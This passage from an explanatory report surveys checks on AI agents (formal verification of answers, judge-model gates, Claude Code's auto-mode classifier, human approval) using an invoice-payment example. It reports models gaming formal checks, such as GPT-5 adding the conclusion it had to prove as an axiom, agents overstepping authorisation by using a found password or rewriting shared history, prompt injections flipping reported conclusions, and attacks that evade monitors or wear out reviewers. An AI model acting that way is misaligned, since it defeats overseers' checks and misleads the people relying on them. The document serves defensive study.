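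However, the service that gave the feedback also did the grading. In a second experiment using the main test's questions, up to ten rounds of revision raised the service's approval rate from 10.5% to 23.6%. A panel of three judge models then graded the final answers and disagreed with over two fifths of the service's approvals, going by the scores that An and colleagues report. The panel also rejects many correct answers, so this is not an error rate, but it is a reason to have a second checker review answers that a model has revised to satisfy the first. The experiment also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. The service approved a revised answer to one of them. When the panel supplied the feedback instead, it approved answers to nine.

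### What the service doesn't check

According to AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service doesn't protect against prompt injection, because it validates whatever text it receives. It also checks only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts doctor's notes and has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service could return "valid".

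Both exclusions follow from how the service treats premises. A "valid" verdict means that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the service doesn't check whether they are. If a hidden instruction makes the agent write that a 9,000-euro invoice is for 3,000 euros, the service accepts that amount and approves the promise to pay within 14 days. To catch the error, the company would have to compare the amount with its own records, which a gate can do without translating text into logic.

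The service also returns its findings without blocking anything, so the company's own software has to act on them. It supports only US English, so it can't check the Lyon branch's replies to French suppliers.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The weak point is faithfulness, which is whether the formal translation means the same thing as the text. Checking that a proof is valid can't detect a wrong translation, as with the trivially true theorem about large payments.

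*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting, the standard example of a specification that omits part of the requirement. Suppose a program must sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

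Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such failures in two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean and prove or disprove each conclusion. When a model did both in one pass, 87–99% of its outputs passed Lean's checks, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. When the models couldn't find a proof, they usually reported this instead of forcing one.

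The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the model not to change its translation in the second. GPT-5 added axioms (statements that a proof may assume) in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Software can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in the first stage, and comparing the stages can't detect that error.

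Judge models don't reliably catch mistranslations either. In one single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 translated a question about a design by Max as one about a design that Max adores, and the judge model checking for unfaithful translations missed the error.

Brunello and colleagues point out that a solver can reach the expected conclusion from incorrect formulas, so a right answer doesn't prove that the translation is right. They call checking a translation's meaning an open challenge. Even the collections of example translations that researchers use to test their systems contain errors.

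### Translating there and back

One way to test a translation is to reverse it. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, published in April, do this in four steps:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without access to the original rule.
3. In a third call, it translates this English into a second formula.
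4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If none exists, they are equivalent.

This method was tested on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas agreed for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they disagreed, a model identified the step that had lost the meaning and repaired it, up to three times. After these repairs, the formulas agreed for 79–95% of the rules.

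With Claude, 55–60% of the diagnoses blamed step 3, which produces a formula used only for comparison. Repairing that step doesn't change the first formula, the one a company would use, so the increase doesn't mean that the number of correct translations rose by the same amount.

A deeper problem is that if steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, every formula passes, right or wrong, because nothing after step 1 depends on the original rule. Suppose the first translation of "pay within 14 days unless the goods are damaged" leaves out the exception. The English version will leave it out too, so the second formula will match the first.

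Agreement is still some evidence that a formula is correct, presumably because a rule that is hard for a model to translate in one step tends to be hard in the others. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's results. One of the 14 that had passed contained a minor error, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed. But when a small language model compared the original rules with their back-translations, it classified about 16% of the passing rules as having changed in meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using even the passing formulas in safety-critical systems without expert review.

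The 26 rules that no repair method could fix in at least one test setting had features typical of legal writing. Some had nested conditions or exceptions, and others had limits that depend on another quantity, which are common in payment terms.

### A description written blind

claimcheck, released in October 2026, also translates the formal version back into English, but it compares the result with the original requirement. One model receives only the specification and describes what it guarantees. A second model, the judge, receives this description and the requirement, and decides whether they promise the same thing.

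The first model works blind because the requirement would bias it. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects a specification about sorting and may describe one that isn't there. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification contains this condition:

```
a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

According to the blind description, the output *c* contains every element of *a* except the last. The judge then only has to detect the mismatch between "last" and "front".

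Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were rewrites that kept the original meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed by treating every edited specification as wrong. The score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of faulty ones rejected. All three rows use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

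| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, plus a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Dafny's verifier had accepted all 182 of the faulty Dafny cases, so verification alone would have caught none of them.

Most of claimcheck's gain over the second row comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the share of faulty specifications caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, which is a poor trade if a faulty specification would control payments. A stronger judge may also make the second step unnecessary. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, higher than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of the four languages. With Gemini as the judge, a version of claimcheck scored within a point of Gemini's single call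 with the list.

### Certificates from a grammar

In these methods a model always does part of the checking. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, a paper from November, replace it with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence. For "Every student read a book", there are two:

∀*y* (Student(*y*) → ∃*x* (Book(*x*) ∧ Read(*y*, *x*)))

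∃*x* (Book(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (Student(*y*) → Read(*y*, *x*)))

In the first, each student may have read a different book. In the second, they all read the same one. FOL-Proof turns each reading into a formula by fixed rules, and a solver checks whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of them. There are four possible results:

- Certified: the translation matches a reading.
- Not derivable: the search was complete and the translation matches none of the readings that FOL-Proof can handle.
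- Abstain: the search was incomplete, the sentence contains an unsupported construction, or the solver ran out of time.
- Invalid candidate: the translation isn't a well-formed formula.

A certificate records the sentence, the grammatical analysis, the chosen reading, the conversion rules and the solver's result, so that someone else can repeat the check.

FOL-Proof's verdicts on translations by small language models matched the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time on each of four benchmarks. The same small models did much worse as judges. On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a deliberately damaged formula, the best small model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the damaged ones, while FOL-Proof made no mistakes. The comparison doesn't include any leading model as a judge.

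The high accuracy comes with many abstentions. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a problem only if FOL-Proof had issued a certificate for every sentence in it. All of the program's answers were right, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the problems on three benchmarks. These benchmarks use simple, repetitive English, and FOL-Proof covers only a limited part of the language. Each new subject area also needs its own conversion rules.

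Even a certificate can mislead, because it proves only that the grammar allows a reading, not that the writer meant it, and the grammar allows some readings that people wouldn't choose. FOL-Proof certified some translations of "Some A is not P" that mean "No A is P". At the invoice company, "Some invoices are not approved" could become "No invoice is approved".

### Strict enough to enforce

A company that wants to enforce a rule may not need an exact translation. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, start from the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might propose four versions:

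- Every request includes some valid credential.
- Every request uses mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates.
- Every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved network address.
- Every request uses mutual TLS and carries a signed token that authorises payments.

The last two versions are the strictest, and the first is the loosest. A version is safe to use as a gate if everything it lets through satisfies the intended rule. A version that is too strict blocks some legitimate requests, but one that is too loose lets violations through.

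The method uses a solver to order the versions by strictness. It then starts from the strictest versions that satisfy the sentence and tries loosening them one step at a time. At each step, a judge model decides whether the additional requests the looser version would allow still satisfy the sentence in its context. For example, if card-industry rules require proof that a client may make payments, the judge should not allow the token requirement to be dropped. The judge can create a security hole only by wrongly allowing a step, because wrongly refusing one leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

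In all 20 cases that experts assessed, the method chose a safe version. Taking the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of them. Arranging the versions by strictness seems to matter, because when the same judge model assessed each version separately, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of the cases and rejected every version in another 30%. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the choices that another model had flagged, so there may be more.

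This approach suits rules that the company translates once and enforces many times. It doesn't help with the agent's reply to the supplier, which must be correct, not just cautious.

### The narration gap

Even a correct translation and a correct proof don't guarantee that the user receives the correct answer, because in many systems a model reads the solver's result and writes a reply in ordinary language. That reply may differ from the result, which Huang and Deng (2026) call the narration gap in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. A certificate covers the solver's result but not the model's reply.

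One study tested five small open models on logical formulas with independently checked answers. The models almost always reported the result correctly without interference, but they reported the opposite conclusion in 61% of trials when the material they read also contained hostile text. Warning them to distrust such text reduced this to 14%, which is still far too high for anyone relying on the proof.

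More than half of the wrong reports repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that only compares the repeated result with the solver's output would pass all of these.

The remedy is to have ordinary software write the conclusion. If the gate finds no matching purchase order, for example, the software can insert the supplier's name into a fixed sentence such as "Payment refused: no open order from [supplier] matches this invoice." Huang and Deng prove that this removes the gap if software can compute the conclusion from the solver's result and the translation was faithful. If a model adds an explanation, no solver has checked it.

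The same gap can occur after Amazon's service returns a "valid" verdict, because the verdict applies only to the text the service received. If an agent then makes the approved answer friendlier or translates it into French for a supplier, the new version needs its own check.

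## What do model judges and human approvers add?

Some questions have no exact test, such as whether a friendly sentence to a supplier gives away too much. The company can put these to a judge model or a person. Sistla and colleagues note that many agent products already have a second model review commands before they run, though this can't provide a formal guarantee. People can't provide one either, so the company needs to know how often each kind of reviewer wrongly approves and how often it wrongly rejects.

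### Scores and thresholds

A judge model reads the proposed request, usually with some of what led up to it, and returns a score. Ray, whose theorem on exact enforcement assumes correct answers to every question, also studied gates that have to rely on fallible ones. Ray's judges return a whole number from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly unsafe), and the gate blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the invoice company tries a judge on 10 violations and 100 permitted requests, with these results:

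| Threshold | Violations missed | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 100 |
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 40 of 100 |

The same judge can be set to be lax or strict, and the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A threshold of 20 might suit payments if someone has time to review the blocked ones, but it would be far too strict for internal notes. *Think Before You Act* switched off one of its airline gate's checks on the airline tasks because the check flagged 26% of transfers to human staff in runs that had otherwise succeeded.

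As with repeated attacks, a low miss rate can add up to a high risk over a long task. If the judge misses each violation with probability β, and a run contains *H* violating steps whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*

If a judge misses each violation independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it misses at least one in a run with seven violating steps is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. To keep that chance at 5%, the judge could miss only about 0.7% of violations.

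Few ordinary runs contain seven violations. If each step is a violation with probability *q*, the chance of missing at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With one violation per hundred steps, that chance is 0.35% over seven steps and 39% over 1,000. In practice, misses aren't independent, because a judge that misses one violation will probably miss the next similar one. This makes a run with at least one miss less likely than the formula suggests, but a run with several misses more likely.

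### The best trade-off for given information

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, to work out how good a gate can be. The best gate ranks every input it might read by the ratio of its frequency among violations to its frequency among permitted requests, then blocks inputs from the highest ratio down until its miss rate is low enough. No other rule based on the same information, including a panel of judges reading the same text, can have fewer false blocks at that miss rate. Actual judges may fall well short of this limit, so a better prompt or a second judge can still help.

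More information can't make the best possible gate worse, but a real judge may fail to use it or even be confused by it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair had identical content and accompanying text, and differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that ignores the source would rank the unauthorised call as riskier 50% of the time. The three models tested all had the information they needed to tell the calls apart. The model with 0.5 billion weights scored 50%, the one with 3 billion scored 56%, and the one with 7 billion scored 97%.

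### Certifying an average risk

A company can choose its threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on the average miss rate. The method, conformal calibration, needs a collection of known violations. Suppose the company has 99 of them and wants to miss at most 5%:

1. The judge scores all 99 violations.
2. The company sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest.
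3. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It escapes only if it scores below the threshold, which means taking one of the five lowest places, so the chance is 5%.

This works for any judge, because a poor one ends up with a very low threshold and many false blocks. The 5% is an average over possible collections of examples and future violations, so a company with an unlucky collection can face a higher risk. For a run with up to *H* violating steps, Ray divides the target by *H*. With seven steps and a total risk of 5%, the target is about 0.7% per step, and the company would need at least 139 known violations before it could allow anything.

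Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. At a 5% risk target, every judge had to block everything because there were too few violations for calibration. The method needs at least 19 for that target, and Ray used half of the violations, which is 17 or 18. The result therefore provides little information about the judges. At a 10% target, the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

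Each item was also just an instruction, without the earlier steps a judge would normally see. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target missed about 6% of violations and blocked 3% of permitted calls.

The guarantee does not hold when someone attacks the system, because it assumes that future violations resemble the known ones, and an attacker can look for violations that don't. In Ray's tests, manipulated input raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The company could restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it could prove a limit on how much any manipulation raises the miss rate. Ray lists this proof as an open problem. Even with a proven limit of 5 points, the company would have to calibrate to a miss rate of zero to meet a 5% target.

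### What the agent does after a block

Another weakness of tests on recorded runs is that blocking an action changes what happens next. Two agents might behave identically when nobody stops them, but after a block, one might give up while the other tries a different forbidden action. No judge can distinguish these agents from recordings made without a gate, however accurately it scores the recordings, so Ray concludes that developers have to rerun the agent with the gate in place.

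Ray did this for 949 attacked AgentDojo runs per setup, with a small model as the agent:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-weight judge, strict threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-weight judge, lenient threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most of the attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls, so it would have stopped most attacks even if it couldn't tell them from legitimate calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it cut completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's improvement could be due to chance.

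In another 389 runs, matched by task, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to the agent choosing a different path after a block and encountering an attack there. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it led to nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

These live tests used only small models. Many of the 23 judges were also small or old, although the panel included Claude Opus 4.5. Results for stronger judges are considerably better.

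### Stronger judges

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether judges respond to permission or only to how dangerous an action sounds. Each scenario keeps the operation the same, such as a particular refund, and changes only the evidence of permission. In one version somebody has delegated the authority to make the refund, and in another they have since withdrawn it. A judge that always blocks refunds gets half of the cases wrong.

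Two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B (an open model that reasons before it answers) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 test cases right. Another, Qwen3Guard, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because its developers built it to detect harmful content, which doesn't include a refund.

In a harder test, the judges read 1,215 requests along with policies written in Cedar or a similar language:

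| Judge | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 of 448 | 10 of 767 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | not given separately | 174 of 767 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 of 448 | not given separately |

In a test that used Cedar's decisions as the correct answers, Qwen3.5-27B matched them 99.1% of the time. A company with rules in Cedar should still let Cedar apply them, since it makes no mistakes of this kind. The test also had no attacker, so it doesn't show how accurate the model would be under attack.

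Adding a second judge helped very little. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve a request eliminated the single wrong approval, but Safeguard vetoed 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

Jing and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B, used as a judge, failed to produce a usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases when asked for a detailed, structured review. The gate blocks a request whenever it can't read the judge's answer, so these failures looked like successful prevention. A company that counts only blocked attacks could easily miss them. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable, but some of the answers were still wrong.

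### Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts by default with auto mode, the judge model Tether was compared with. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in the year, explains how the judge, which the company calls a classifier, reviews an action:

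1. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, a fast first stage answers only whether to block, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage wants to block, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

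The two stages amount to two thresholds, and Anthropic measured both:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage cuts false blocks to about a twentieth but roughly triples misses. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

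In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

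The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. Anthropic also found that adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. But without that text, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

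The classifier also reviews tasks that one agent delegates to another. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent requests appears authorised. The classifier therefore has to catch an unauthorised task when it is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

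Anthropic has since commissioned outside tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that improvements made after attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, cut the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. In another company's test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so almost all of the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier.

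Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead measured how readily the classifier allows calls that the user's task doesn't need. For the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, they proposed thousands of unnecessary calls, such as changing the wrong standing order. They weighted each call by its potential harm, so that an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as a pointless read. With this weighting, auto mode allowed 30% of the unnecessary calls. A list of permitted tool names, with no limits on the arguments, would have allowed 36%. Four other defences using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, allowed 8% to 11%.

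The tightest of those four, Permission Assistant, is also a judge model. It reads the user's request and a single proposed call and predicts whether the user would permit it. It let through 96% of the calls that the tasks required, so it wasn't simply blocking more calls of every kind. Its success suggests that what a judge is asked to decide matters as much as which model it uses. Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and an unnecessary call may be none of these. The 30% figure for auto mode is rough, because Sharma and colleagues had to measure it indirectly by instructing the agent to propose each call, and the agent sometimes refused.

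### Approval fatigue

Judge models look better when compared with a tired person. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers did coding work without knowing what the study was measuring, and at some point in each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

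The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both miss the same command much more often than they would if they were good at catching different commands.

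Anthropic sells the product that did better in the experiment, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't hurt them. People probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also reports results from real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

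Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

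Even an alert user may lack the information they need because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, it may not be in the action at all. In the Tether example, the upload command looks the same whether or not the status report contains the inventory. The paper also cites evidence that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because they get less practice at the work itself. They also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, especially when overloaded. The paper is a review that argues a position, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the experiment with the testers fits its argument well.

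### Which decisions to leave to people

People did better in a study that gave them fewer prompts, written in plainer language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and emails, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven, and a model reviewing the actions blocked about 54%, a difference that could easily be chance.

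A third group wrote standing rules first, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

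The owner of the invoice company can still answer some questions that no judge model can, such as what the owner wants. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A rejection isn't necessarily a good decision, but the difference suggests that people actually read the plans. A plan is also about the user's own goals, which the user knows best. But Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, so the company still has to check each later action, as Soteria does.

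People can also find out things that aren't in the company's records. The owner can walk to the warehouse to see whether the paper arrived, or call the supplier on a known number to confirm a change of bank. This is the only real check on Rule C, the rule about genuine invoices, but the owner only has time to do it for a few payments a day.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make an action's consequences clearer, including whether it can be undone. The payer's question to the owner could read: "Pay 6,000 euros to the paper supplier for order 2207? The bank can't reverse this. Has the paper arrived?" The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. The software shouldn't stop asking just because the owner has approved 30 payments in a row.

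Some products already sort actions by how much human attention they need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. The paper also mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out. The invoice company could guard against such attacks by limiting how many questions the owner gets in a day and holding any further payments until the next morning.

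## Which checks are feasible together, and what do they cost?

Most exact checks take milliseconds. A check that calls a language model takes seconds, and a question to the owner can take hours. The invoice company can run exact checks on all seven requests, but it has to choose where to use the slower ones.

### Measured delays

Few of the published figures come with details of the hardware, so they are useful mainly for their order of magnitude.

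| Check | Added delay | Date and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with flow tracking (FORGE) | 0.19 ms at the monitor, 0.72 ms including the agent's side | 2026, 32 airline agents at once on GPT-5.2 |
| Monitor outside the agent's virtual machine (Kairos) | 1.9 ms per file operation, 1.2 ms per network request | 2026 |
| Second look at a web page just before acting | under 50 ms per step | 2026, browser agent |
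| Estimate of which inputs a model used (Sightline) | up to 0.2 s per call | 2026 |
| Trial run of a shell command (Caper) | 0.5 s if allowed, 1.5 s if blocked | 2026 |
| Judge model's decision on that command | about 3 s | 2026 |
| Rerun of the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer | 2.59 s | 2025, Llama 3, same type of graphics processor |
| Translation of an answer into logic | 5–15 s on average | undated, Amazon's service, three model calls |

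Checking a digital signature takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond, but exchanging a token for one with narrower permissions also requires a request to the authorisation server. For attestation, Liu and colleagues cite a test in which running language models inside the protected modes of Intel processors (SGX and TDX) added less than 10% overhead. They also call this kind of protection impractical on edge devices, which have limited computing power and energy.

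Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether, but they report that strace, which records each command's system calls, slowed their experiments. They suggest replacing it with a faster tool.

### Why blocks cost more than decisions

A gate's decision time is a poor guide to how much it slows an agent. On airline tasks, FORGE raised the average run time from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds and the average cost from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. On AgentDojo, it raised the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds with rules on individual arguments, and to 10.2 seconds with the stricter policy that bars consequential actions after an agent has read untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of such increases to the extra model calls after a block.

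In the airline and retail tests, FORGE blocked at least one call in 199 runs, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of them. Often the agent had made a mistake it could correct, such as skipping a confirmation. A mistaken block is worse because the agent has no error to correct, so a person has to step in.

### The budget for one invoice

Suppose the company receives 40 proper invoices a day. At 0.72 milliseconds per decision, checking all seven requests against exact rules would add about 5 milliseconds per invoice. Translating the three messages into logic would take nine model calls and add 15 to 45 seconds per invoice, or 10 to 30 minutes of waiting a day.

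The company could accept that delay, since an invoice due in two weeks can wait 45 seconds. The low approval rate is a bigger problem. In Amazon's main test, the service approved only 14.9% of correct answers. If each of the three messages had that chance of approval, independently of the others, the service would approve all three for about 0.3% of proper invoices (0.149³). The rate reached 45.5% on the Ryanair policy after people had corrected the rules, but even then all three messages would pass for only about 9% of proper invoices.

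Revising the rejected messages helps, but each revision needs another check. An and colleagues report that 68.8% of answers that started as "satisfiable" became "valid" within five rounds, after an average of 1.45 rounds. Including the original check, that is about 2.45 checks, which take 12 to 37 seconds, plus the time to rewrite the answer. None of the answers that started as "impossible" became valid. AWS charges for every validation request, whatever the verdict.

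False blocks also add up across ordinary gates. If each of seven independent checks wrongly blocks 2% of permitted requests, the share of proper invoices that at least one of them stops is

1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 13%

That is about five invoices a day for somebody to sort out. If all seven checks wrongly blocked the same unusual invoices, the share would be 2%, and the real share is probably somewhere between the two. To keep the total at 1% with independent checks, each could wrongly block only about 0.14% of requests. Claude Code's two-stage classifier has a false-block rate of 0.4%, so it would wrongly stop about 2.8% of invoices if the company used it seven times, but it achieves that rate by missing more violations.

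### The work of writing rules

The time people spend writing rules can be a bigger burden than the computing needed to enforce them. Palumbo and colleagues needed several dozen rules for each of their two customer-service policies. Sistla and colleagues recall that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

A company should audit its gates again whenever it changes models. Reddy and colleagues chose their airline gates using GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 also did better overall with those gates, but it did worse on three tasks where the gates intervened.

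A model can draft the rules, but people still have to review them. Amazon's service turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and reviewing each rule for one minute would take about 24 hours. AWS limits each uploaded document to 50,000 characters, so a text of this length would need roughly eleven uploads. More variables also slow every later check, which is one reason to write a separate policy for each subject.

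The invoice company has it much easier. Its payment rule is five lines long, and the owner can read it in a minute.

### The case for and against checking everything

Liu and colleagues argue for broad coverage because one subverted model can undermine a whole system. They also warn against adopting only some zero trust measures. For example, if a company verifies identities but doesn't monitor what happens afterwards, an attacker who gets in once can stay. They expect training costs to be relatively low because these measures don't require large-scale retraining.

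The survey's own comparison also lists drawbacks, namely "extremely high implementation complexity", expensive operation, the need for a highly skilled team and a possible loss of performance. These ratings are qualitative, so they don't measure how much security each additional check adds. The comparison also recommends the older, boundary-based approach where computing resources are scarce. That recommendation is awkward because the survey is about edge devices, which are often short of them.

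In the survey's main example, a framework for self-driving cars, every message between models passes through a cloud gateway, although the models run in or near the car to avoid delays. If the system also translated each output into logic at the speed of Amazon's service, a car travelling at 100 km/h would cover 140 to 420 metres before the check finished.

The survey is right about coverage for exact checks, which take little time and compute and make no errors as long as the rules and records are correct. Its argument is weaker for judge models and translations, because each extra use may catch another violation but also adds delay and might block legitimate work.

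### A workable order

The company can match the checks to the risk:

1. On every request, software checks the signature, the permissions, the form and the written rules, and records the result.
2. Where secrets or untrusted text are present, software also tracks the flow of data. For an invoice, this starts when the reader opens the email. Trial runs are useful only for agents that can run shell commands, which none of these three needs.
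3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, a judge model compares the action with what the owner asked for.
4. Before a rare and irreversible action, the owner decides. This covers payments above 5,000 euros, first payments to new suppliers and changes of bank details.

For the paper supplier's invoice of 6,000 euros, the two approaches compare like this:

| | Every check wherever it applies | Ordered by risk |
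|---|---|---|
| Exact rules with flow tracking | 7 requests, about 5 ms | 7 requests, about 5 ms |
| Judge model | 7 requests, about 21 s | the payment, about 3 s |
| Translation into logic | 3 messages, 15–45 s | none |
| Questions to the owner | 7 | 1 |
| Proper invoices stopped by the judge, at 2% per decision | 13% | 2% |

In the second approach, no judge reads the reader's summary, so an injected instruction can reach the planner. The company relies on the later checks to stop any resulting harmful payment. This is reasonable only if every route to the bank passes through those checks.

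Ordinary software should also use the tool's name and the amount to decide which actions are consequential. If a model sorted actions by risk, an attacker could try to make it classify a payment as routine. The 5,000-euro threshold should apply to the total paid to a supplier each day, so nobody can avoid the owner by splitting a payment.

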